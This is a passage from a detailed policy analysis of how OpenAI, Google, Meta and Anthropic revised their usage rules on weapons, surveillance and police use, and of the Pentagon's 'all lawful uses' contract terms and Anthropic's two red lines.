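| From 10 January 2024 | No ban on the field | "Develop or use weapons" is an example of harm | A clearer policy with "service-specific guidance" |
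| From 29 October 2025 | "National security or intelligence purposes" need approval | Bans "development, procurement, or use" | One set of policies for all products |
| From 20 November 2026 | Law enforcement needs approval too | Same words, but partners may get exceptions to "certain restrictions" | The principles and the approval requirements, but not the exceptions |

### Google's withdrawn pledge

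Google never had a blanket ban on military use. In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. Google ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to ...". It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose violated widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

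In the same announcement, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and veterans' healthcare. OpenAI later said it needed to drop its ban to do this same work. Google's announcement shows that a company could publicly allow such work while ruling out weapons.

The pledge was also vague in places. Software that sorts drone footage has many purposes, and lawyers could dispute whether causing injury is the "principal" one or whether the software "directly" facilitates it. The surveillance clause depended on international norms that Google did not specify. The pledge was therefore less sweeping than OpenAI's old ban and harder to apply. But it still committed Google not to build certain kinds of technology, and employees or journalists could check a project against it.

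On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles and dropped the list. The new version has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It keeps the phrase "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", which in 2018 helped define the technologies Google would refuse to build, but now uses it for a standard that human oversight and due diligence should help Google's work align with. A manager who wanted to turn down a weapons contract could cite a specific sentence in the 2018 text, but under the 2025 text would have to argue that the oversight was inadequate.

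In a post explaining Google's reasons, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing for leadership within "an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. This is a serious argument for working with democratic governments, but a weaker one for dropping the whole list. Google had worked with the US military in other areas while the list stood, and the clause against surveillance that violates international norms seems to fit the values the post appeals to.

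The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, objected the next day. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) accused the company of breaking its promise and replacing it with "imprecise commitments", and noted that the change came shortly after President Trump had overturned his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. As its example of imprecision, EPIC quoted the aim to "create AI that protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security". "Imprecise" is too mild a criticism, because that aim expresses a hope and restricts nothing. The new principles no longer have a rule on weapons, so their fault on that subject is omission rather than vagueness.

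The 2018 pledge covered Google's own conduct, not its customers', so a customer who built a weapon with Google's tools did not break it. Withdrawing the pledge did not change any rule that customers had agreed to. But Klyman had found no weapons clause in Google's policy for customers, so that policy could not replace the pledge for anyone who had relied on it to keep Google's AI out of weapons.

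### Meta's waiver

Meta left its wording unchanged. The acceptable use policy for Llama 2, published in 2023, forbids using the model for activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals", and the first examples are "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Like OpenAI's old ban, this one sits under a heading about physical harm, so a lawyer could again argue that it doesn't cover harmless paperwork. But the list is wider than OpenAI's was because it names espionage, so an intelligence analyst could hardly argue that their work isn't on it.

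On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used an early Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. The company could do little more, since the researchers had the model's weights. Three days later Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that the company was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta made similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

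Clegg's case resembled the one Google would make three months later. He argued that American open models should succeed over Chinese ones, and that the United States and its allies would be safer if their governments used them. He gave the example of Oracle, which was using Llama to help aircraft technicians with maintenance documents. A more plainly military example was Scale AI, which was adapting Llama to help national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

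Meta kept the ban in the licence, and the policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still prohibits "military, warfare" use and espionage. Meta allows the Pentagon to use Llama despite this clause, which on its own implies the opposite. In September 2025 it extended access to governments in France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and EU institutions.

Meta had a practical reason to keep the ban and grant exemptions. A copyright owner can permit one user to do what its licence forbids others to do, and keeping the clause preserves Meta's grounds for objecting when a foreign army uses the model without permission. The rule also remains as clear as before for everyone without an exemption. A Brazilian army officer can read it and know that military use is forbidden, whereas under OpenAI's policy the same officer would have to apply and wait. But the exemptions changed the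 ban from a judgment that military use was too dangerous for an open model into a judgment about which militaries to trust. For the trusted militaries, Clegg's announcement gave examples of approved work but no new rule setting the limits of that approval.

### Which changes left a trace

A program that compares successive versions of a policy would have flagged OpenAI's deletion, although a human reader might still have missed it among the other edits. The program would have found nothing at Meta, where the clause did not change, and would have caught Google's change only if someone had also tracked its page of principles along with the customer terms. Yet Meta and Google made their changes public themselves, though these were harder to detect this way, while the changelog entry for OpenAI's most far-reaching deletion did not mention it.

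| Change | What it permitted | Did the company announce it? | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deletes "military and warfare" (January 2024) | Military work short of weapons, injury or surveillance | Only as a "clearer" policy | The Intercept, within days; Bai's memo does not mention it |
| Meta exempts US national security users (November 2024) | Military and intelligence use of Llama by US agencies and their contractors, later by allies | Yes, but the clause stayed the same | The public, from Meta's statement |
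| Google withdraws its list (February 2025) | Weapons and surveillance work that Google had ruled out for itself | Yes, as an update of its principles | WIRED reported the change; EPIC objected the next day |
| OpenAI's approval clause (October 2025) | National security and intelligence work, once OpenAI approves it | The new text appeared weeks ahead; the changelog omits the clause | Databricks hosts a copy from before it took effect |
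| OpenAI's exceptions and wider approval clause (November 2026) | Otherwise forbidden uses by approved partners; police now need approval | A month ahead, though the summaries omit the power to grant exceptions | EconoTimes, which led with the rule for resellers |

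## Exceptions written for government customers

Meta opened Llama to chosen governments without editing its ban, whereas Anthropic's policy provides for such exceptions in advance. It lets the company sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor its restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities". The contract and the safeguards must be adequate, "in Anthropic's judgment", to mitigate the harms the policy addresses.

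The first version of Anthropic's policy, the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), has no paragraph on exceptions for government customers. Anthropic had added one by 6 June 2024, and its wording is the same today, though the prohibitions around it have changed a good deal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, lists five versions of the policy, effective on 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 26 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026. What a government may do with Claude, Anthropic's model, depends on both the public rules and that government's contract, and the two seem to have moved in opposite directions since 2024.

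### Using weapons and making them

In 2023 Anthropic told customers not to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons". An artillery officer who asked Claude to calculate firing angles for a howitzer would have broken that rule, because firing a weapon is using it. In the version of 6 June 2024, Anthropic changed the verbs to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute", which added production and modification but dropped use. The weapons clause no longer clearly covered the officer's request, though the request might still have broken a separate rule against facilitating "any act of violence".

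Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, a post from that same month, still listed "the design or use of weapons" among the things the company's general policy restricted. Anthropic may have thought the rule on violence covered use, or the policy's drafter may have dropped "utilize" while tidying the sentence. Either way, a customer who relied on the post would have expected a broader weapons clause than the policy contained.

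Anthropic changed the verbs in its weapons clause again in September 2025. Under the version ConductAtlas recorded, customers could not "produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire" weapons, and the clause no longer mentioned marketing or distribution. A licensed gun shop that asked for an advertisement for a hunting rifle would have broken the 2024 clause but not this one. The new version also named high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic mentioned none of this in its announcement. The Verge, a technology news site, compared the two texts in *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* and pointed out that the company had not highlighted the changes.

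The November 2026 clause is much more specific. Anthropic now forbids developing or operating software for targeting, fire control or engagement, and it forbids mounting weapons on drones or other unmanned platforms. The word "operate" again covers much of what "utilize" did, and the artillery officer's request is plainly fire control. The older versions described weapons as systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". The new one refers to "lethal or destructive force", which would include a device for wrecking unmanned radar masts. It also adds "retrofitted hardware", such as a hobby drone with a grenade release.

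The 2026 policy also says that it does not categorically prohibit any industry from using Claude, so a missile manufacturer, for example, can use Claude for payroll.

### Tracking people and managing battlefields

The 2023 policy had two rules on surveillance. One barred all customers from tracking a person's "location, behavior, or communication" without consent. The other barred businesses from gathering information on people in order to track, target or identify them, and gave four examples: facial recognition, covert tracking, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications".

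Battlefield management usually means software that shows commanders where forces are and helps to direct them. The 2023, 2024 and 2026 texts use the term without defining it, and always as an example of tracking people rather than under weapons. The rule may cover battlefield software only when it tracks people who haven't consented, in which case an army could use Claude to route its own fuel trucks. Or it may forbid all battlefield management as tracking, including routing those trucks. Anthropic could settle which reading is right by adding one sentence. Both readings rule out a map of enemy positions, since enemy soldiers don't consent to appear on it.

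In 2024 the company combined the two rules into a ban on tracking someone's "physical location, emotional state, or communication" without consent. The 2026 version adds biometrics, movements, online activities, associations and property, and it applies to the "analysis of previously collected data". It also forbids customers from building or improving tools for the surveillance it prohibits.

The phrase about collected data affects the analyst who wants a summary of intercepted messages. Under Anthropic's current wording, the unit's lawyer can no longer call the summary office work, at least if it helps the unit track particular people. The analyst cannot use Claude for it unless a contract lifts the restriction.

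### The police rules of 2025

Anthropic's 2023 policy banned "any law enforcement application" but made exceptions for US agencies. They could use Claude for back-office work, and for finding missing persons "and other applications" that did not impair civil liberties. The phrase "and other applications" was so broad that it could have cancelled the ban. In June 2024 Anthropic narrowed it to "other related applications", but also stopped limiting the exceptions to US agencies.

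In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had rewritten this passage because the exceptions were confusing, and said the rewrite "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". But the new text appears to allow some police work that the 2024 text forbade, such as a detective's request that Claude reconstruct the course of a warehouse fire from alarm logs. The 2024 text forbade this because it is neither back-office work nor a search for a missing person, the two exceptions. The 2025 heading, which Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* quotes, covers only "Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes". The company's summary listed the restricted areas as surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring, and the detective's request involves none of these.

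The policy had therefore changed from forbidding all police uses except those it listed to allowing all except those it prohibited. Anthropic's statement is wrong as a description of the text, though it may still be accurate about enforcement if the company had never objected to harmless investigative work.

The statement holds up better on surveillance. In September 2025, two senior White House officials told the news site Semafor that contractors working with the FBI and the Secret Service had run into obstacles when they tried to use Claude for surveillance, according to *White House officials reportedly frustrated by Anthropic’s law enforcement AI limits*. The officials also complained that the policy used vague terms, and they suspected that Anthropic enforced it selectively for political reasons. The term "battlefield management" is vague, but the ban on tracking people without their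 consent is less so, and the contractors' trouble suggests that this ban did restrict them.

### How much of the 2026 rewrite is clarification

According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the latest changes are "intended to clarify existing rules", with new examples drawn from misuse the company had seen in the past year. There is good evidence for this on weapons. In September, two months before the new wording took effect, the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) described how Anthropic had blocked attempts in Yemen, Russia and China to develop missiles, drones and weapons software with Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* describes a related case, in which the drones were to select targets and detonate without a human in the loop. Anthropic evidently thought its existing rules covered such work. But it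 also restricts which countries its customers may be in, so it could probably have closed some of these accounts without a weapons clause.

There is similar evidence on surveillance. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy*, which was online by December 2025, already told customers not to let AI agents track people's "online activities, behaviors, or movements". That guidance forbade tracking "without notification or consent", so telling people may have been enough, whereas the 2026 policy requires consent. An employer that tells staff it is logging their browsing might have satisfied the guidance but could break the new rule.

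Other changes go beyond clarification. The 2024 clause on criminal justice forbade "determinations", such as those on parole and sentencing. The 2026 clause also forbids suggestions, and covers decisions to investigate, arrest or charge someone. Software that recommends which suspect detectives should look into first now clearly breaks the rule, even if a person makes the final decision. Anthropic also used to reserve the right to restrict customers if it "learned" of a violation. As Rijo points out, it now need only "suspect" one, although it has added a warning as a milder response.

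Anthropic's rules on searches for missing persons show how a clarification can go wrong. The 2024 policy explicitly allowed police to analyse data to find missing persons, and in 2025 Anthropic said it still supported the analytical uses it had already permitted. The 2026 policy has no such exception and forbids tracking people without consent through stored data, giving "monitoring in law enforcement investigations" as an example. A missing teenager has not consented to a search of their phone records. The policy does exempt "legal research and analysis by law enforcement agencies or courts", which could mean analysis of the law or any lawful analysis. Even on the broader reading, the exemption probably doesn't cover these searches, because it excludes purposes that the section prohibits. Anthropic almost certainly doesn't want to stop such searches, but a police lawyer would have to advise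 against them under the new text.

Anthropic presents the controls on physical equipment as an addition. If hardware such as a drone acts on Claude's output without human approval, a qualified person must be able to observe and stop it. The hardware must also stop or hold a safe state when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. In its drone-swarm contest, by contrast, the Pentagon asked for software that keeps working when jamming cuts it off from its operator.

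"Most" therefore reasonably describes the edits on weapons and tracking, but not the criminal justice clause. Even a pure clarification affects customers. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, Cornelißen (2026) warns product teams that a client or their own legal department can hold them to a rule once it is explicit.

| In force from | Weapons | Tracking and police work | Government paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
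| 15 September 2023 | Covers use as well as design and marketing | Bans police use, with exceptions for US agencies | None |
| 6 June 2024 | Drops use; adds production and modification | Keeps the ban; the exceptions are no longer limited to US agencies | Contracts may tailor restrictions |
| 15 September 2025 | Drops marketing and distribution; names weapons of mass destruction | Bans only certain kinds of police use | Unchanged |
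| 12 November 2026 | Adds targeting, fire control and arming drones | Adds stored data and decisions on whom to investigate | Unchanged |

### What the first exceptions allowed

These rules apply to a government customer unless its contract changes them. Anthropic described its first such contracts in the June 2024 post, when it made its Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet models available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud. The exceptions allowed "carefully selected government agencies" to use the models for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Anthropic's examples included fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activities early enough for diplomats to act.

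All other restrictions remained, including those on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions also applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's framework for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities. The company has since released far more capable models, and it is unclear whether this limit still applies.

Two analysts who want to summarize identical batches of messages could now be subject to different rules. If the messages come from a foreign network, an analyst at a selected American agency can probably summarize them under the agency's contract. The public rule against tracking people applies to an analyst at Belgian military intelligence, unless Belgium has its own contract. Neither analyst could learn from the policy which rules apply to the other.

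The 2024 post set out a fairly narrow permission, with a stated purpose and a list of uses that stayed forbidden. The paragraph in the policy has no such limits. It lets Anthropic tailor restrictions for any government it chooses and doesn't name a prohibition that every contract must keep, so Anthropic could widen its exceptions without revising the policy. OpenAI's newer power to grant exceptions, by contrast, comes with published principles that approved partners must respect.

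### What government customers have had since

Government offices do not automatically get an exception when they buy Claude. The terms that the reseller Carahsoft publishes for US government buyers require them to follow Anthropic's public usage policy and to cooperate with the company's reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service. An agency that accepted Anthropic's offer of Claude for $1, which Gizmodo mentions, did not necessarily get the same terms as the intelligence agencies.

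Anthropic built a separate service, ClaudeGov, which a company representative said was developed specifically for the intelligence community. The representative also said it had "High" authorisation from FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses cloud services. That authorisation lets agencies use the service with sensitive government data, but no one can learn from it which requests the contract permits.

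By 2026 the reported uses went well beyond the examples from 2024. AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China linked access*, which summarises a company statement, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning, cyber operations, and modelling and simulation. Operational planning is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public ban on battlefield management unless the Pentagon's contract lifts the ban or Anthropic interprets it narrowly. The public policy also forbids entering computer systems without the owner's authorisation. A foreign army would not give that authorisation, so either the cyber operations were defensive or the contract allowed more than the policy does.

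In that statement, made during its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic also said its contracts with the department had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, which includes catching foreign spies inside the United States. According to AI Spectrum India, it also supported partially autonomous defence systems.

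In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic had said that the restriction on designing or using weapons still applied to its government customers, whether or not the weapons were autonomous. This suggests that the Pentagon's permissions grew, but doesn't prove it, because the 2026 statement named two uses that the contracts had never included, and the contracts may well have excluded others. Still, someone comparing only the public versions would see Anthropic's weapons rules getting stricter, and would probably draw the wrong conclusion about its largest military customer.

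### Fitting the rule to the customer

A public policy has to work for millions of customers whom the company knows little about. A ban on tracking people without consent makes sense when the customer may be a stalker or a suspicious employer. But a foreign intelligence service's job is to watch people without their consent, and in a democracy it does so under statutes and legislative oversight. A single rule for both would either allow the stalker's tracking or block the service's work. Exceptions avoid this problem, and they let Anthropic tighten its public weapons clause in 2026 and still keep a military customer. OpenAI had instead made room for lawful military work in 2024 by deleting its ban for everyone.

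The paragraph ties exceptions to a customer's "legal authorities", but Anthropic has explained why that limit isn't enough. In its 2026 statement, the company pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and argued that the law had not caught up with AI. If that is right, an exception that follows the law will sometimes allow surveillance that Anthropic considers wrong. Preventing that surveillance then depends on the additional restrictions in the contract, which the public cannot read.

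Some officials have the opposite objection to the arrangement. One told Semafor that Anthropic's policy amounted to a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies work, Gizmodo reports. The words "in Anthropic's judgment" do let a private company decide which public bodies get exceptions and for what. The complaint has some force because an agency that Anthropic turns down can't check whether the company gave another agency more leeway, even though companies may choose their customers and an agency that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere.

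The public knows even less, and ConductAtlas points out that no mechanism exists for disclosing which exceptions Anthropic has granted. Customers can sign up for an email when Anthropic changes its Usage Policy or any of four other documents, but not when it grants a government exception. If a newspaper reported that a border agency was using Claude for facial recognition, readers couldn't tell whether the agency was breaking the policy or had a contract that allowed this use. With such contracts in place, Anthropic could honestly say that all its customers follow their terms.

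Secrecy has a legitimate purpose here, because a detailed list of an intelligence agency's tasks would be useful to its targets. But the June 2024 post described what the exceptions were for, which restrictions remained and which class of model the exceptions covered, without naming an agency or revealing an operation. Anthropic could publish a dated update of that description each time the terms change.

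## Contracts that allow all lawful uses

When Anthropic grants a government customer an exception, it decides how far to relax its own rules. Under an all-lawful-uses clause, the developer gives up that decision, and the customer may use the model for anything the law permits. In practice, the limit is the customer's reading of the law, which for the Pentagon usually means the opinion of its own lawyers.

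How much freedom the clause gives depends on how much the law forbids. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, an essay by a former CIA lawyer, argues that the law forbids very little in national security. Only a few statutes restrict which weapons the US military may use, such as the ban on chemical and biological weapons, and none of them concerns AI. The essay adds that a customer who has agreed to keep to lawful purposes does not breach the contract by doing something that is only arguably illegal. Courts have decided few national security cases, so the legality of many uses is open to argument. The clause therefore favours the customer where the law is unclear, whereas a specific ban applies whether or not the use is legal.

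### What the 2025 contracts required

The dispute over this clause grew out of a set of prototype contracts. On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The announcement mentioned work for AI agents but no limits on use.

More detail came out in September 2026, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act produced over 400 pages of contract papers. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, besides providing access to their models, the companies had to brief the Pentagon on how the models performed and what later ones might do, comment on its AI strategy, join simulated exercises and forecast the risks of their products. In return they could receive briefings on military operations and threats.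 All four also agreed to refine their models for areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

The papers show that the companies were advising the military on how to use AI, so none of them can fairly present itself as a distant supplier of a general-purpose product. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers also cast doubt on the limits the companies say they placed on the military, because the companies had already agreed to build "autonomous systems". That phrase is weak evidence, since an autonomous system can be a supply truck or a program that patches servers. The government blacked out the deliverables it added later, which might have shown what it was buying.

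### Anthropic's two red lines

The Department of War (2026) made lawful use its standard in an AI strategy that Hegseth issued on 9 January. The strategy called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Defense One (2026) explained that under the new language, a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general. The strategy did not include the clause itself, and Inside Government Contracts (2026) noted soon afterwards that the department had not published it.

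Anthropic wanted two exceptions to this standard, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values, even where outdated law allowed it. He said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. More reliable models could therefore remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but not his objection to mass surveillance.

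The two exceptions still allowed a lot of military work. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran for purposes including "target identification". Anthropic's restriction on weapons doesn't forbid this if a person decides whether to strike.

The Pentagon set a deadline of Friday 27 February. The day before, Anthropic rejected its latest draft, saying it made "virtually no progress" on either exception (Fortune, 2026). The company also said the draft contained legalese that would let the department disregard the safeguards "at will". Neither side has published the draft, so outsiders can't check this complaint. It is at least plausible, because the wording OpenAI signed a day later has many loopholes.

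On 27 February President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) described it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, so a shipbuilder could still use Claude for its payroll.

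The Pentagon issued a second designation against Anthropic under a different statute. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026) reports that a judge blocked the first in August and an appeals court upheld the second in September. By then, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

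### OpenAI's wording on weapons

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on 27 February. They had been negotiating for some time. Biddle found that both had signed a document about an expanded contract on 6 February, though they dispute which text they agreed to. On the night of 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named two of the company's principles, on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. He wrote that the department "reflects them in law and policy, and we put them into our agreement", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026). This could mean that the agreement only repeated existing legal limits, in which case OpenAI had accepted roughly what Anthropic refused, or that it added new ones, in which case the Pentagon had given OpenAI something it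 denied Anthropic.

The clauses that OpenAI published the next day fit the first reading better. They begin by letting the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", with three qualifications. Use must be consistent with "applicable law", which adds nothing to "lawful", and with "operational requirements", which the military sets. It must also be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which could restrict use, but the published text does not name any.

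In the sentence on weapons, the department promises not to use the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons. A model that picks a target from drone footage and waits for an officer's approval does not act independently. It is less clear whether a model acts independently when an officer chooses the area and hour beforehand but the model picks the targets. "Direct" is also vague, because it could mean choosing targets or merely telling drones where to fly.

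The weapons promise in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it forbids only what another rule already forbids. The main candidate for such a rule is Directive 3000.09, which requires human judgment, and that may not be the same as control. A former CIA lawyer concludes in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* that the paragraph on weapons "effectively achieves nothing". That is slightly too harsh, because if the Pentagon broke one of these rules, it would also breach the contract, and OpenAI could terminate it.

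The clause on other "high-stakes decisions" likewise covers only decisions that already need a person's approval "under the same authorities". The last sentence on weapons cites the directive by date and requires testing before deployment, but doesn't forbid any type of weapon.

OpenAI's public red line, by contrast, has no conditions: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." OpenAI argues that running the model only in the cloud makes up for the difference between the red line and the contract, because a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that a model in the cloud can steer a weapon remotely, just as a human pilot steers a drone. OpenAI's argument holds only for a weapon that has to keep working when an enemy jams its signals.

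### Surveillance and the March addendum

The first version of the contract addressed surveillance mostly by listing laws. The department would comply with the Fourth Amendment, a surveillance statute, a security statute, and Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence work. It would also not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. But monitoring is arguably constrained if it has almost any limit, such as deleting the records after five years. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that the listed laws are not much of a barrier either. For a decade, the government relied on the surveillance statute to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

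MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deems 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026) reports that OpenAI added new terms on 2 March and that Altman admitted the company "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". Under these terms, nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The department also accepts that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through buying or using commercial data about people. This is an improvement, because it is the first published wording in the contract that seems to forbid something the law may allow, but it leaves several loopholes.

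First, the introductory phrase "Consistent with applicable laws" may mean that the ban is consistent with the law, or that it prohibits only what the law already prohibits.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are a bigger problem, because agencies that buy large datasets generally treat the Americans in them as incidental. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one per cent of the users were American, the purchase covered 980,000 Americans, and the military could still say it had not deliberately tracked any of them.

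"Surveillance" has a narrow official meaning too. The government has long held that collecting people's data is surveillance, but searching that data later is not. "Tracking" and "monitoring" might cover those searches, but the laws the contract cites generally don't define either term.

The terms also protect only some people. A "U.S. person" under surveillance law is mainly a citizen or permanent resident, and "national" adds a small number of people from American Samoa and Swains Island. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* points out that this leaves out undocumented immigrants and foreigners who are legally in the country for a short time. The author suspects that the Pentagon wanted the phrase for that reason, but there is no direct evidence of this.

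OpenAI also reported that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This commitment excludes the part of the Pentagon with the most surveillance data. It is unclear whether it also covers an analyst in an army division's intelligence unit who wants a summary of intercepted messages, because such a unit is not obviously an agency like the NSA. Laperruque asks whether an agency could avoid the exclusion by having another office run its requests.

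### The May agreements

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight suppliers on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. According to a spokesperson in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some of the suppliers were still settling the details.

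The public knows very little about these agreements except that they allow "lawful operational use". In July, US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had identical terms, whether any had received narrower language than the Pentagon offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February.

The Pentagon has eight suppliers and can choose which one gets a task, so the loosest contract does more to determine what the military can do than the strictest. If one supplier's contract allows all lawful uses without further limits, the Pentagon can send it work that OpenAI's contract forbids, provided that supplier's model is good enough. OpenAI had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company, but nobody outside the department and the companies knows whether the others accepted them.

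### If the law or the directive changes

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so its systems must meet the current standards even if the government later relaxes them. *All Lawful Use*, whose authors are not lawyers but consulted an expert in national security law, argues instead that a reference to lawful purposes normally follows the law as it changes. It also questions whether the contract's later clauses override its opening permission.

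The published text supports OpenAI only on testing. The sentence on testing cites the directive of "25 January 2023", and a drafter would probably not have included the date unless it mattered. But the sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, and the surveillance clause cites an "applicable" directive. If the Pentagon removed the requirement for human judgment from its directive, OpenAI could still insist on the 2023 testing rules, but it would have much more trouble insisting on human control, since no department policy would require it.

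This became a practical question in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. The January strategy had already created a "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that are not in statute, and the directive is one of these. The Department of War did not say whether the board could waive it, but the board's powers, as described, seem broad enough.

A contract that refers to the law as it changes can also help the developer. If Congress banned the military from analysing bought data about Americans, that use would no longer be lawful, so every all-lawful-uses clause would exclude it. The best wording for OpenAI would therefore keep today's rules as a minimum and add any stricter ones that come later. One sentence could do that, and OpenAI's stated intention suggests it would not object.

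OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships, published in July, avoid some of these problems because they set limits of their own. They define appropriate human judgment independently of the Pentagon's directive, so a new directive would not change the definition. OpenAI also warns that reviewers may defer to a system or lack time to assess its output. It promises to consider whether they can exercise real judgment, so a person who clicks "approve" every twenty seconds would probably not be enough.

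The principles' surveillance terms are also broader than those in the March addendum. They protect everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including undocumented immigrants and visitors, and they mention analysis as well as collection. But they reject only analysis that is "unauthorized or unconstrained". A government could argue that a programme with a legal memo and a list of internal controls is neither, so the principles partly bring back the reliance on law that they seemed to avoid.

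It is also unclear whether the principles bind the Pentagon. The published contract terms are four months older than the principles and do not mention them. OpenAI reserves the right to narrow, suspend or end a partnership that departs from the principles, but it can also revise them.

### Location data under three sets of terms

Suppose an army headquarters near the Mexican border buys six months of location records for 400,000 phones from a data broker. The records contain no names, but the address where a phone spends every night reveals who owns it. The staff ask a model to find every phone that entered a military zone and determine where its owner, in most cases an American, lives and works.

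The government buys location data without a warrant, and nobody can be sure that this is legal. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that electronic location tracking required a warrant. Laperruque notes that the government has never published its legal reasons for buying the data without one and that no independent court has reviewed the practice.

Under a contract that allows all lawful uses and sets no other limits, the army's lawyers conclude that the purchase was legal, and the work goes ahead. The developer may disagree, but it has no court ruling to cite, and a use that is only arguably illegal does not break the contract.

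Anthropic's red line on mass domestic surveillance applies whether or not the surveillance is legal. The company gave purchased records of Americans' movements as its example. The word "mass" is vague. It plainly includes records from 400,000 phones and excludes those from a single phone, but Anthropic has not said how it would treat records from 300.

OpenAI's original February terms would probably have allowed the request, as long as the army set some constraints. The March addendum seems to forbid it. The army could argue that it was looking for smugglers and that the Americans were incidental. That might excuse buying the data, but the staff then deliberately asked the model where each owner lives. The army could also argue that surveillance ended when it collected the records. But the addendum mentions the "use" of bought data, and that word would be unnecessary if only collection counted.

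The result changes if the staff ask for something slightly different:

| Request | Anthropic's red line | OpenAI's March addendum | Bare all-lawful-uses clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the owners of all the phones that entered the zone | Forbids it | Forbids it on the plain reading | Allows it if the Pentagon's lawyers think it lawful |
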